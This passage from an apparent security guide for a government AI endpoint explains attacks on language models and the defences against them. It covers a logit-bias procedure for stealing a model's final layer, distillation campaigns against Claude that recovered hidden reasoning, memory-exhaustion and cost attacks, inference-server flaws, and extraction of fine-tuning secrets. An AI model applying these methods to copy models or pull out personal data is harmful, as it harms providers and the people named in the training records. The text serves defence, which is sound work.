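In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues turned this into an attack. Rounding errors blur the exact rank, so they looked for a sharp drop in the table's singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes. On five of six open models, the number of values before the drop was within one of the true width. For GPT-2 Small, they counted 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions. The same calculation recovers W multiplied by an unknown d-by-d table.

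Commercial endpoints didn't return every score. But before the attack became public, some returned the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens and accepted a "logit bias", a number the caller could add to chosen tokens' scores. Together, these two features were enough:

1. The attacker picks a prompt and finds its likeliest token, R.
2. They add the same large bias B to four other tokens, which pushes all four into the top five with R.
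3. They read the five log-probabilities. Each is a score minus the same constant, so the constant cancels out when they subtract one from another. For each boosted token i, the difference in original scores is z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B, where y is a returned log-probability.
4. They repeat this with the next four tokens until they have the whole vocabulary.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the method takes 12,500 queries per prompt. A model of width 2,048 requires at least 2,048 prompts, or about 25.6 million queries. Each query was tiny, which made the total more manageable. Carlini and colleagues tried the method on five OpenAI models with the company's permission.

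| OpenAI model | Width | Cost to find the width | Cost to recover the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues suggest, among other defences, forbidding callers to use logit bias and log-probabilities in the same request, because having both makes the attack about ten times cheaper. Hiding the probabilities alone isn't enough, because an attacker can raise one token's bias until that token becomes the answer, and the size of the bias reveals the score. The best method of this kind needed 3.7 queries per score,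 compared with a quarter of a query when probabilities were available.

The attack is now mostly useful as an example of how options that look harmless can create a risk when combined. It recovers only the model's last layer, and its inventors saw no obvious way to recover the others. In a model with 70 billion weights, a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 128,000, that layer holds about 1.05 billion weights, or 1.5% of the total.

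### Copying a model from its answers

An attacker who wants a model's abilities can train another model on its answers instead of stealing its weights. Developers use this method, called distillation, to make smaller versions of their own models. It becomes an attack when someone does it covertly to another company's model.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The numbers were much larger by September, according to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

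| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Anthropic attributed and counted this traffic itself, and it competes with the companies it names. The same month, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) made similar accusations in a joint advisory, which names six companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The advisory makes it hard to doubt that the campaigns happened, but the exact counts still depend on Anthropic's attribution.

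A single request in such a campaign looks ordinary, so a filter that examines one prompt at a time would let it through. One typical prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Anthropic noticed the campaign because variations of that prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

The attackers especially wanted the model's reasoning, the working it produces before an answer, because a copy learns more from it than from the answer alone. Claude's interface returned a coded reference to that reasoning instead of the full text. Anthropic found that Moonshot saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text. OpenAI had a comparable problem from July. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that the operators extracted protected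 reasoning without breaking its encryption or getting into a database. An agency's endpoint should make any such reference work only for the user and session that received it. The personnel assistant's hidden reasoning, for example, may well quote Lee's memo.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new defences had cut the amount of harvested data by around 90 to 99 percent. But attackers move to weaker targets. Zhipu gave up copying the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model and switched to an older Claude model and another company's leading model, because it judged their safeguards weaker. An agency that improves its endpoint should therefore switch off the old one, even if a few programs still use it.

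NSA, CISA and FBI advise AI companies to subtly alter responses to users they suspect of copying their models, so that the stolen data is less useful. This would be a bad fit for Dana's office, because if the detector made a mistake, Dana would receive a subtly wrong letter with no warning. An agency should block the account and call the user instead. If it rents a model, it should ask whether the vendor ever alters answers on government accounts.

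### When only the tuning is secret

Anyone can download the base model that Dana's office uses, so an attacker gains nothing by stealing it. The last-layer attack would mostly recover a table that is already public. Carlini and colleagues point out that changes in that table could reveal something about how a provider fine-tunes its models, but many adapters leave the last layer alone, and when they do, the attacker would find no change.

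Copying the assistant from its answers becomes easier because the attacker can start with the same base model and only has to teach it what the adapter changed. Since several thousand letters were enough to train the adapter, several thousand of the assistant's answers might be enough to train a reasonably good imitation. That number is a tiny fraction of what the Chinese companies collected.

The copy's value depends on what the model was tuned to do. Few people would go to much trouble to copy a model tuned to write letters about leave in the agency's house style. But if the agency tuned a model to flag suspicious travel-card claims, someone with a copy could privately test false claims on it until one passed, and then submit that claim.

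If the base model is public, attackers can also run it on their own computers, where the agency has no quotas or logs, to search for prompts that break it. They can then send only the best prompts to the real endpoint. Some will fail because the adapter has changed the model, but the agency will see far fewer failed attempts than it otherwise would. The base model's name is therefore worth keeping out of error messages and public documents, though this will delay attackers only a little, since an experienced attacker can often guess a model's family from its answers.

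### Blocking the service or running up the bill

Attackers can overload a model with a few long prompts. For a typical model with 70 billion weights, the server stores about 0.33 megabytes of intermediate numbers for each token it is processing. A prompt of 128,000 tokens, about the length of a 300-page book, takes up 42 gigabytes of memory. If the server has 320 gigabytes and the weights occupy 140, four such prompts nearly fill the rest, and other users have to wait.

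An employee could cause the same problem by pasting in four long reports. Limiting ordinary prompts to 16,000 tokens would reduce the memory each one uses to about 5 gigabytes. Dana could still ask about a long report, because retrieval would select the relevant passages. A separate queue could handle the occasional job that needs the whole document.

When an agency pays by the token, an attacker can waste its money while leaving the service running. DoD calls this cost harvesting. Ten requests a second, each with 100,000 tokens, use a million tokens a second. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, that costs $432,000 a day. A badly written agent stuck in a loop could also run up a large bill, though probably more slowly.

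Criminals already steal the keys that would let them do this. In one case Anthropic describes, attackers took a company's AI keys from its software vendors and used one for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Another operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code.

An attacker can use chaff data to waste security staff's time. Thousands of suspicious-looking prompts can flood the staff with alerts and hide a real attack among them. DoD also warns that hostile queries can drive up the cost of monitoring. If a second model checks every prompt for attacks, the agency pays to run two models on each junk prompt. A limit on requests protects both models if the system applies it before either one runs.

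### Flaws in the server software

The software that runs the model also reads requests, opens files and returns errors, and attackers can exploit mistakes in any of these steps. In August 2025, the security company Wiz described three flaws in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server that an attacker could combine without logging in. An oversized request produced an error message containing the name of a private area of the server's memory. Triton also let callers share memory with it, but didn't check that the area they named was theirs. An attacker could use the leaked name to read and change the private memory, and from there take over the server.

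Such an attacker could copy the adapter, read Dana's prompts and change the answers. NVIDIA fixed the flaws, but vLLM, a widely used open-source server, had a similar pair in early 2026 (CVE-2026-22778). A faulty image produced an error that revealed a memory address, which made it easier to run code through a malicious video. The personnel assistant has no use for video, so its server shouldn't have a video decoder switched on. SP 800-53 control SI-11 requires error messages to omit information an attacker could use. The endpoint can return a short error number and keep the details for administrators.

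Some flaws spread when developers copy each other's code. Oligo Security reported in November 2025 that inference software from Meta, NVIDIA and several open-source projects accepted network data in Python's pickle format, which can run hidden code when a program opens it. An agency that patches one server might therefore still have the same flaw in another. Staff who reject pickle files when they import weights could also miss the flaw, because this data arrives while the server is running.

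Other servers are open to the internet. SentinelOne and Censys reported in January 2026 that they had found about 175,000 computers in 130 countries running exposed copies of Ollama, a popular program for running open models. Nearly half were set up to let the model call tools. The count covered most of a year and included many machines on home networks, so it provides little evidence about federal systems. But Ollama normally accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, so somebody had usually changed a setting. A developer in Dana's agency could make the same change on a test machine to let a colleague use the model.

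Attackers look for such machines. The security company GreyNoise recorded more than 80,000 sessions in 11 days around New Year 2026 from two addresses probing for dozens of models. The questions were harmless, such as how many states there are in the United States, and were apparently meant to identify which model answered. Nothing in them would have triggered a content filter.

### Attack tools in December 2026

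A flaw in one server matters more if an attacker can use it to reach the rest of the network, and AI models have become much better at this. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) on its hardest simulated company network. The designers strengthened the network's security and didn't plant a way in. Both OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run, which the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

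*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model had 12 runs. Succeeding in all 12 is fairly strong evidence of a high success rate, because a model with a true rate below about 78% would do so less than 5% of the time.

That estimate applies only under the test's conditions, which favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so a member of the public using the ordinary service would not get the same help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, during which a human team might have noticed the intruder, but it cost about $50 in computing, so an attacker could try many agencies.

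Tests on real software had more mixed results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had a 39% success rate at finding unknown flaws on hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges.

Everyday attacks are less inventive. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes a blog post in which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September, but that none of the weaknesses involved were new. The attackers combined public hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. They were faster and more persistent at finding mistakes that organizations hadn't fixed.

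The NCSC responded to the AISI result by advising organizations to expose less to the internet and patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Patching an inference server within hours is difficult because an update can change the model's speed or answers, so staff need to test it. If a serious flaw appears, the agency can take the endpoint offline until the patch is ready, since Dana's office could write letters without the assistant for an afternoon. The agency should decide in advance who may give that order.

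### Who can reach the endpoint

The first protection is a private network path. The endpoint should have no public address and accept connections only from the server that runs Dana's application. Her laptop connects to the application and has no route to the model. An attacker has to get into the agency's network, and probably into that one server, before they can try to exploit any of the flaws above.

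The endpoint should verify a caller's identity even when the caller is on the right network. With ordinary web encryption, only the server presents a certificate to prove its identity. Mutual authentication requires one from the caller too, so the endpoint can refuse a program that an intruder has installed on a neighbouring machine. Control IA-9 covers authentication between services. The application's private key should stay in protected hardware if possible, because a key in an ordinary file is easier to steal.

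The certificate identifies the application but not the person using it. With each request, the application should therefore send a signed token that names Dana and expires after a few minutes. The agency can then apply her permissions and quota, and cut off her account without stopping everyone else's work. It can't do any of this if every request arrives under one shared service account, the same shortcut that can let a clerk retrieve Lee's memo.

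Identity checks also make copying the model harder. Alibaba could keep replacing banned accounts by opening new ones with false details. An attacker inside an agency can't easily create 3,500 fake employees with government identity cards, so they would have to steal real accounts, and some of the owners would notice.

### What each caller may ask for

Dana's application needs much less from the endpoint than the team that tests the model does. The agency can give each its own access.

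| Feature | Dana's application | Test team |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Off | On, for listed test accounts |
| Logit bias | Off | Off; on briefly if a test needs it, and never with probabilities |
| Model listing | One neutral name, such as "letters" | Exact models, adapters and versions |
| File upload | PDF and Word files, up to a set size | Prepared test files |
| Links to files | Blocked | Blocked |
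| Tool calls | The model proposes; the application checks and runs | Simulated tools |
| Daily limits | Per person, in tokens and requests | Higher, for the length of the test |

Testers can use token probabilities to see when the model was close to giving a different answer, but Dana only needs the letter. If the office wants the application to flag uncertain answers, the server can compute a simple warning and return it without the probabilities.

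An attacker who sees a name such as "70b-personnel-adapter-v3" in the model list can learn the model's approximate size and that there is an adapter worth copying. A neutral name hides these details from callers, but staff still need to know which version produced a faulty letter, so the system should record the real version internally.

An uploaded file leaves another copy of controlled information on the server, and the software that opens it may have a flaw like the one in vLLM's video handling. An isolated program can convert each upload to text, pass the text on and delete the original. It shouldn't accept a link in place of a file, because an attacker could use the link to make the server fetch an internal page that the attacker cannot reach directly.

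With tool calls, the important choice is where the tool runs. Suppose the model proposes looking up Lee's grade in the personnel database. If the inference server does the lookup, it needs its own access to the database, and anyone who takes over the server gets that access too. It's safer for the model to return the proposal as text. The application can then check Dana's permissions and do the lookup itself.

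### A separate door for administrators

Inference software often exposes administrative functions through the same interface that answers queries. Ollama's interface lets a caller delete models as well as query them, and it doesn't require a login by default. vLLM has an option to load new adapters through its interface while it is running. Its developers warn against using that option in production outside an isolated and fully trusted environment. They also warn in the documentation that vLLM's built-in API key protects only some of the server's URL paths, so a team that relies on the key alone may leave others open.

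The agency should put a gateway in front of the server and set it to pass on only requests for the functions Dana's application uses. Administrators can reach the other functions through a different address, from designated machines, with separate accounts and multifactor login. An attacker who steals the application's certificate could then query the model but couldn't replace it. DoD recommends this kind of separation for models through control SC-2, and it also recommends multifactor login for privileged accounts.

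### How far a quota goes

A daily quota can't tell Dana from someone using her account, but it limits what that person can take. Suppose a copier needs N answers averaging t tokens, and has k accounts with a quota of Q output tokens a day each. The copying takes

N t / (k Q) days.

If the assistant's letters average 500 tokens and the daily quota is 50,000 tokens, each account can collect 100 letters a day. The table applies this rate to three sizes of campaign. The first is a guess at the size needed to imitate the office's adapter. The other two match the smallest campaign in Anthropic's February report and Alibaba's in September.

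| Answers needed | One account | Ten accounts | 3,500 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 30 days | 3 days | Under a day |
| 150,000 | About 4 years | 150 days | Under a day |
| 151 million | About 4,100 years | About 410 years | About 14 months |

At the peak, Alibaba made nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 860 per account. A daily limit of 100 exchanges per account would have cut the total by almost 90%, unless Alibaba opened more accounts.

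The quota is much less useful for protecting the adapter. Someone with one stolen account could copy it in a month without exceeding the limit. Lowering the quota to 20,000 tokens would extend that to 75 days, but Dana might reach the limit whenever she had a large batch of letters to prepare. It would be better to keep the higher quota and also watch monthly totals. Few specialists write 100 letters every day, so a week at that rate is reason to call the account's owner. NSA, CISA and FBI similarly recommend looking for new accounts that immediately use the maximum.

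The agency should limit requests as well as tokens. Each query in the last-layer attack needs only one output token, so a daily quota of 50,000 output tokens would allow 50,000 queries a day. At that rate, 25.6 million queries would take 512 days, but at 300 requests a day they would take more than 230 years. Few people would use this attack on a public base model, but the same limit stops other attacks that need many short queries.

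Each person should have a separate quota. If the whole office shares one, an attacker with a single stolen account can use it up and leave everyone else without the assistant.

### Usefulness against exposure

OpenAI's government service is an example of a restricted endpoint. Agencies must send API requests to a separate government address, where OpenAI offers six methods. Two generate responses, and the others handle conversations, files, uploads and moderation. OpenAI does not offer fine-tuning, model listing or embeddings there. Without embeddings, an agency that wants to build its own retrieval index has to run an embedding model elsewhere. In the chat product, web search uses OpenAI's stored copies of pages instead of visiting live sites. This keeps a hostile page from receiving data through the visit, though the stored copy may be out of date.

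The restrictions also create work. Government customers must use one exact version of OpenAI's command-line coding tool, with an unmodified settings file. This makes it easier for OpenAI to know what its customers are running, but they can't install an urgent fix until OpenAI approves a newer version. The tool also requires an API key, because government customers can't yet sign in with a personal workspace account. An agency should give each developer a separate key and replace the keys often.

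GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's unclassified platform, had gone further by September 2026 and offered no API access, as one official complained to Vincent. Without an API, there are no keys for criminals to find in an app, and outsiders have fewer ways to automate bulk copying. Someone with a stolen login can still write a script that operates the web page, and the lack of an API also keeps honest users from automating their own work.

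People who find the official tool too limited may use a private one instead. The same official pays for Claude at home, though there is no indication that the official gave it any government information. Another official told Vincent that staff may not bring in a product unless they have run it through AI at least once. Under that pressure, somebody with a weak official tool and a good private one will eventually paste in something they shouldn't. The department would then have no control over the endpoint and no record of the request.

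For Dana's office, a limited API is better than none. The letters application could start with permission to generate text, using its own certificate and staying within each specialist's quota. If another team wants to build an agent that reads incoming mail, it can apply for access separately, and the agency can test how the agent handles a hostile email before connecting it.

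## What fine-tuning data leaves in the weights, and who may then use the model

An endpoint can check who is asking and how often, but not where an answer came from. Dana's office trained its adapter on several thousand past letters, including Lee's suspension letter. A colleague who isn't allowed to open Lee's file can still use the assistant. The search filter keeps Lee's memo out of that colleague's prompts, but it doesn't affect what the adapter learned from the letter.

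### How training text comes back out

Much of what an adapter learns from the letters is general, such as a preference for the office's usual opening sentence. But training can also cause memorization, where the model becomes much more likely to produce one exact string, such as the phone number that follows "You can reach Lee at".

In an extraction attack, someone gets the model to write out a memorized string. The simplest method is to type the words that came before the string in the training data and let the model continue. An outsider would rarely know those words, but a colleague might, because personnel letters follow templates. Someone who has seen one suspension letter knows most of the wording of the others and only has to change the name.

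A model can give a correct answer without having memorized it, by copying text already in the prompt or by guessing. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore calls for a matched comparison, in which the tester also tries comparable text that was never in the training data. If the model reproduces both equally often, the test has found no memorization.

Membership inference has a narrower aim, which is to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. The attacker measures how well the model predicts the record, because models usually predict text from their training better than similar new text. If the base model is public, as it is for Dana's office, the attacker can compare the two models directly:

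score(z) = log p_tuned(z) − log p_base(z),

where p(z) is the probability a model gives to the whole text z. A high score suggests that the office trained on z. This can do harm even if the attacker learns nothing else. If an office trained an adapter only on disciplinary letters, anyone who can show that a letter to Lee was among them has learned that Lee faced discipline.

Dana's endpoint doesn't return token probabilities, which makes membership inference harder. Extraction needs only the text of the answers, so hiding the probabilities doesn't prevent it.

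### What experiments on fine-tuned models found

In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) ran the clearest test of how repeating a secret in the training data affects whether a model reveals it. They mixed 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each repeated between 1 and 50 times, into a training set of 75,000 other examples and trained adapters for four small models. They then gave each model the text that preceded a secret and counted how often the secret appeared in the output.

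Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, ran a similar test on emails from the energy company Enron. They trained adapters on 14,500 ordinary emails plus 2,000 that contained phone numbers, which they repeated up to five times. The table shows the percentage of secrets each team extracted.

| Model | Test | Once | Twice | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times | 50 times |
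|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Noor and colleagues | 0 | 0.2 | 16.4 | 64.4 | 94.7 | 100 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Noor and colleagues | 0.8 | 9.1 | 46.9 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 100 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Noor and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 7.7 | 61.7 |
| VaultGemma-1B | Noor and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.3 | 45.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Al Sahili and colleagues | 33.5 | 37.6 | 73.6 | – | – | – |
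| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Al Sahili and colleagues | 44.8 | 60.8 | 94.4 | – | – | – |

The two teams tested the same Llama model, but the extraction rate for secrets that appeared once was zero in one test and 33.5% in the other. Training settings could explain some of the gap. When Noor and colleagues chose settings separately for each model, the rate for Gemma-3-1B rose from zero to an average of 29.8%, with large differences between runs. The Enron emails could also explain some of the gap, because people put their phone numbers in their signatures, and a number counted as appearing once may have been in other emails too. The Enron results also include no extraction rate for the untuned models, which may already have been trained on these widely shared emails.

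An agency therefore can't use a published figure to estimate its own risk. It can add invented phone numbers to a test copy of its training data, leave out a matching set of numbers, fine-tune a model on that copy, and try to extract both sets from the model.

VaultGemma's developers trained it from scratch with a formal privacy method, and it had the best results of the six models. But it still revealed nearly half of the secrets that appeared 50 times in its fine-tuning data. A privacy guarantee for the original training data doesn't cover the records an agency adds later.

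Repetition itself seems to cause the leakage. Noor and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B on the same 50 secrets at different frequencies, and extraction rose from 0% when each secret appeared once to 90% when each appeared ten times. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, a 2025 survey, describes a similar pattern in earlier work. However, *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that frequency poorly predicts which personal data a tuned model memorizes. The findings may be compatible, because in ordinary records common strings differ from rare ones in many ways besides frequency.

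Removing duplicate letters wouldn't solve the personnel office's problem, because the same secret appears in documents that differ from one another. Lee's name and the travel-card charge are in the proposal, the decision and any letter about an appeal.

Larger models tend to memorize more. Al Sahili and colleagues also tested models that had not been fine-tuned, using passages that had appeared once in the models' training data. The share they could extract rose from 19.8% for a model with 125 million weights to 70.6% for one with 6 billion, although the benchmark's designers had chosen passages that were fairly easy to extract. *FictionalQA* (2025) cites several studies in which larger models needed fewer repetitions to memorize text. The fine-tuning tests above used models with 1 to 2 billion weights, so a 70-billion-weight model would probably leak more at the same settings.

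The office also can't easily find the risky letters and remove them. Noor and colleagues used a membership score that separated training records from new ones with an AUC as high as 0.98 in some settings. (AUC is the chance that a random training record scores above a random new one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) When they used the same score to predict which secrets an attacker could extract, the AUC was only 0.54.

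### The rule for access

Bhatt and colleagues propose a rule that doesn't depend on any of these measurements. If an organization tunes a public model on a set of documents, it may give the tuned model only to people who are allowed to read every one of those documents.

They start from the fact that any training document can influence any answer, sometimes as a paraphrase. An output filter can detect phone numbers, but it can't determine whether an answer to Bob came from a document that Bob may not read. Scrubbing the training data and limiting memorization make a leak less likely but don't rule it out. But if only people who may read every training document can use the model, it can't reveal anything from those documents that its users weren't already allowed to know, even if it memorized them all word for word.

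For a model M and training documents D, the permitted users are

U(M) = {u : u may read every d in D}.

On a classified network, this also determines the model's label. To use M, a user's label must dominate the labels of all the documents d₁, …, dₙ, which it does exactly when it dominates their join. Hence

label(M) = join of label(d₁), …, label(dₙ).

Suppose Marcus's office fine-tunes a model on 4,000 Unclassified letters, 900 Secret ORCHID reports and one Top Secret GRANITE memo. The model's label is Top Secret with both compartments, so including that one memo could bar nearly everyone in the office from using the model. Any need-to-know restrictions on individual documents further reduce the number of people who may use it.

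The same thing happens on Dana's unclassified system. If each specialist may read only their own cases and the supervisor may read all of them, only the supervisor may use an adapter trained on the whole collection. The office must either train the adapter on fewer letters or limit who can use it.

Bhatt and colleagues suggest using a table of who may read what to choose the training documents and the model's users. If an administrator names the users, software can keep only the documents that all of them may read. Otherwise, it can look for a group of people and a set of documents such that everyone in the group may read everything in the set. Maximizing the number of people times the number of documents favors both more users and more training data. Finding the exact maximum can take impractically long, so Microsoft's Copilot Tuning product uses a shortcut. It treats each distinct access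 list as a candidate group, finds the documents that everyone on the list may read, and adds anyone else who may read them all.

The largest block isn't always the most useful. If five specialists share 1,200 letters and two disciplinary specialists share 4,000, the first block has 6,000 person-document pairs and the second has 8,000. The software would select the second block and leave three specialists without a tuned assistant. An office that wants a common tool should name the users itself.

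### Is the rule too strict?

One objection to the rule is that it treats a tiny chance of a leak as a certainty. In most of the matched tests by Noor and colleagues, nobody could extract a secret that appeared only once. Authorizing officials accept small risks in other systems, so they could arguably accept this one.

Even a low rate can expose many people. If 5,000 letters each contain one phone number, a rate of 0.8% would expose 40 of them, and the Enron rate of 33.5% would expose 1,675. Both rates come from simple attacks, and a more persistent attacker could find more secrets.

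Extraction tests also miss information that no single letter reveals. Suppose an adapter is trained on 300 letters that refuse requests to transfer to the Denver office, and all of them hint that the office will close. The adapter may learn to mention the closure to anyone who asks about a transfer. A test for copied phone numbers would not detect this, even though the model learned the secret through the normal process of training.

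The rule is hard to relax for classified documents because the clearance and need-to-know requirements have no exception for information that leaks only occasionally. For CUI, an official who has tested the adapter might reasonably accept some risk from details that appear only once in the training data. An exception would be hard to justify for facts repeated across hundreds of letters.

Changing the training data is often better than relaxing the rule. The office could replace names, addresses and case details in the letters with invented ones, then have a specialist check the letters before training, because automated scrubbing alone would miss some details. The edited letters would still teach the adapter the office's style, and because they are new documents, more people may be able to read them.

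*Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (Ruiz and Sell, 2024) describes TRACLM, a series of models the Army tuned on more than 4,300 public, unclassified publications from an Army website. Because the training data was public, nothing in it limits who may use the models. The third version answered 69.9% of a set of military exam questions correctly, compared with 60.8% for the standard chat version of the same base model, so tuning on public documents can add useful knowledge. But Llama 3, a newer model of similar size, scored 72.9% without Army tuning. An office should therefore test a newer base model before deciding to train its own.

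### One service for people with different permissions

Some organizations will still want to train on restricted documents and serve everyone from one system. The most direct way is to train a separate model for each combination of compartments that a user might hold. With k compartments, there are

2ᵏ − 1

combinations, not counting people who hold none and can use the base model. Three compartments (A, B and C) need up to seven models, for A, B, C, AB, AC, BC and ABC. Ten compartments need up to 1,023. An office with 40 people would need at most 40 models, since it can skip combinations that nobody holds, but it would have to train and test each one.

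Researchers have proposed several cheaper designs. The table compares them for ten compartments.

| Design | Training needed | Can restricted data affect an unauthorized user's model? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model per combination | Up to 1,023 models | No | Cost of training and testing |
| One adapter per compartment | 10 adapters | No | Poor results on questions that span compartments |
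| Two models that must agree | 2 models, then 10 further tunings | Yes, but the design suppresses it | Fails if both models learn the same secret |
| Removable modules | 1 full training run with 10 modules | Yes, through the shared part | The agency must train the model from scratch |

*SecureLLM* (Alabdulkareem, Arnold and colleagues, 2024) trains a separate adapter on each collection of data. When someone logs in, the system attaches only the adapters for collections that person may read. It runs the model once with each attached adapter and, for every possible next token, keeps the highest score. The attached adapters were never trained on other collections, so the design satisfies Bhatt and colleagues' rule. Ordinary access-control software still has to pick the right adapters, and a bug in it could attach one that the user shouldn't have.

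The difficulty is combining what the adapters have learned. Alabdulkareem and colleagues tested the design on three sets of databases by asking Llama-2-7B to turn questions into database queries. They scored each query by the number of edits needed to correct it, relative to the length of the correct query, so zero is perfect. The combined adapters averaged 0.21, compared with 0.35 for one model trained on all three sets and 0.78 for the better of two earlier ways of combining adapters. On questions that ChatGPT had reworded, the combined adapters and the jointly trained model scored about the same, at 0.30 and 0.28.

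The jointly trained model is a weak baseline for the combined adapters, because it produced a fully correct query less than 4% of the time on questions that needed more than one set of databases. Alabdulkareem and colleagues don't report the equivalent figure for the combined adapters. A model trained on examples of every combination got at least 98% of the original questions right, so the task was possible. The design looks suitable for an office whose questions usually concern one compartment. It is slower for people with many permissions, because the model must run ten times per token for a user with ten compartments.

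*DOMBA* (Segal, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025) divides the restricted collections into two groups and trains a model on each. To generate an answer, it combines the two models' probabilities so that a token is likely only if both models give it a high probability.

Suppose one model trained on disciplinary files and the other on recruitment files, and the text so far is "Lee was suspended for misusing a". The disciplinary model might give "travel" a probability of 0.9, and the recruitment model 0.001. An ordinary average, the arithmetic mean, is

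(0.9 + 0.001) / 2 ≈ 0.45,

so the combined model would often reveal the secret. The harmonic mean is

2 × 0.9 × 0.001 / (0.9 + 0.001) ≈ 0.002,

which stays close to the lower value. This is a simplified version of the method. DOMBA first divides each probability by a typical value for that model (the geometric mean over the vocabulary), and its final version takes the smaller of the two results. It then rescales the results to add up to one.

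The system must still be useful to people who may read disciplinary files. For them, the designers train a copy of the recruitment model on those files, so that both models can supply the relevant facts.

Segal and colleagues prove a limit on how far the combined model can raise a token above the level that either model gave it. Writing r for a probability after the division,

r_combined(t) ≤ γ × min(r₁(t), r₂(t)),

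where γ depends on how much the two models differ on average. In tests on recipes and film reviews, the largest increase they saw was 4.69 times. With an ordinary average, it reached 13 billion times.

DOMBA also predicted permitted text nearly as well as an unrestricted model tuned on all the data. On recipes, its perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) was 16.9, compared with 15.6 for the unrestricted model and 27.9 for separate models that each trained on one collection. An attack that tried to recognize secrets had an AUC of 0.54 on recipes and 0.62 on reviews, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, compared with more than 0.8 against the unrestricted model. DOMBA therefore leaks much less, though the attack on reviews still did better than guessing. The base model had only 117 million weights, so these results may not carry over to current models.

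The proof helps only if no secret appears in both groups. In a personnel office, secrets often would. Lee's suspension is recorded in the disciplinary file and also in the payroll file, because Lee lost two weeks' pay. If those files are in different groups, both models are trained on the suspension, and combining the models does not hide it. The office could put related collections in the same group, but in a small agency almost everything may be related.

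**Removable modules.** *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAM, a method that separates subjects while training a model from scratch. GRAM adds a small module for each restricted subject to every layer of the network. Training on a virology text, for example, always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the shared core. The operator can later switch off that module for unauthorized users.

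Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with separate models that had never trained on the restricted subjects. In a test with 800 million weights and four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity, GRAM came close to the separate models with a fifth of the training. In tests with up to 5 billion weights, it still stayed close to a model trained without the restricted subjects. Adapters on a core that had never seen the restricted subjects did about as well, but they generally got worse when the operator switched on several at once, while GRAM's modules did not.

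GRAM had a clearer advantage over filtering when half of the training data had no subject labels. Filtering can't remove a virology paper that nobody has labelled, so the filtered model learns from it. Roland and colleagues found that the filtered model predicted a forbidden subject as well as an ordinary model would after 85% of its training, compared with 60% for GRAM with the module off. GRAM's figure is far from zero partly because general language skills help with every subject. An agency with a large, badly labelled archive might find GRAM's advantage useful.

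GRAM doesn't guarantee secrecy. In the 800-million-weight test, the program updated the shared core on about half of the restricted batches, so a name or date could end up in weights that everyone uses. Setting that share to zero would prevent this, but the model would learn the restricted subjects less well. The tests also measured skill in broad subjects and didn't check whether the model could reveal a particular secret. GRAM is better suited to a developer that wants to restrict dangerous abilities than to an agency that wants to hide Lee's file. An agency that starts from a downloaded model can't use GRAM, because the separation has to happen during the original training.

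### Adding noise during training

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. Let A be a randomized training procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

If ε is small, training is almost equally likely to produce the same adapter with or without Lee's letter, so someone who studies the adapter can learn very little about the letter. δ is a small allowance for cases where the limit set by ε fails.

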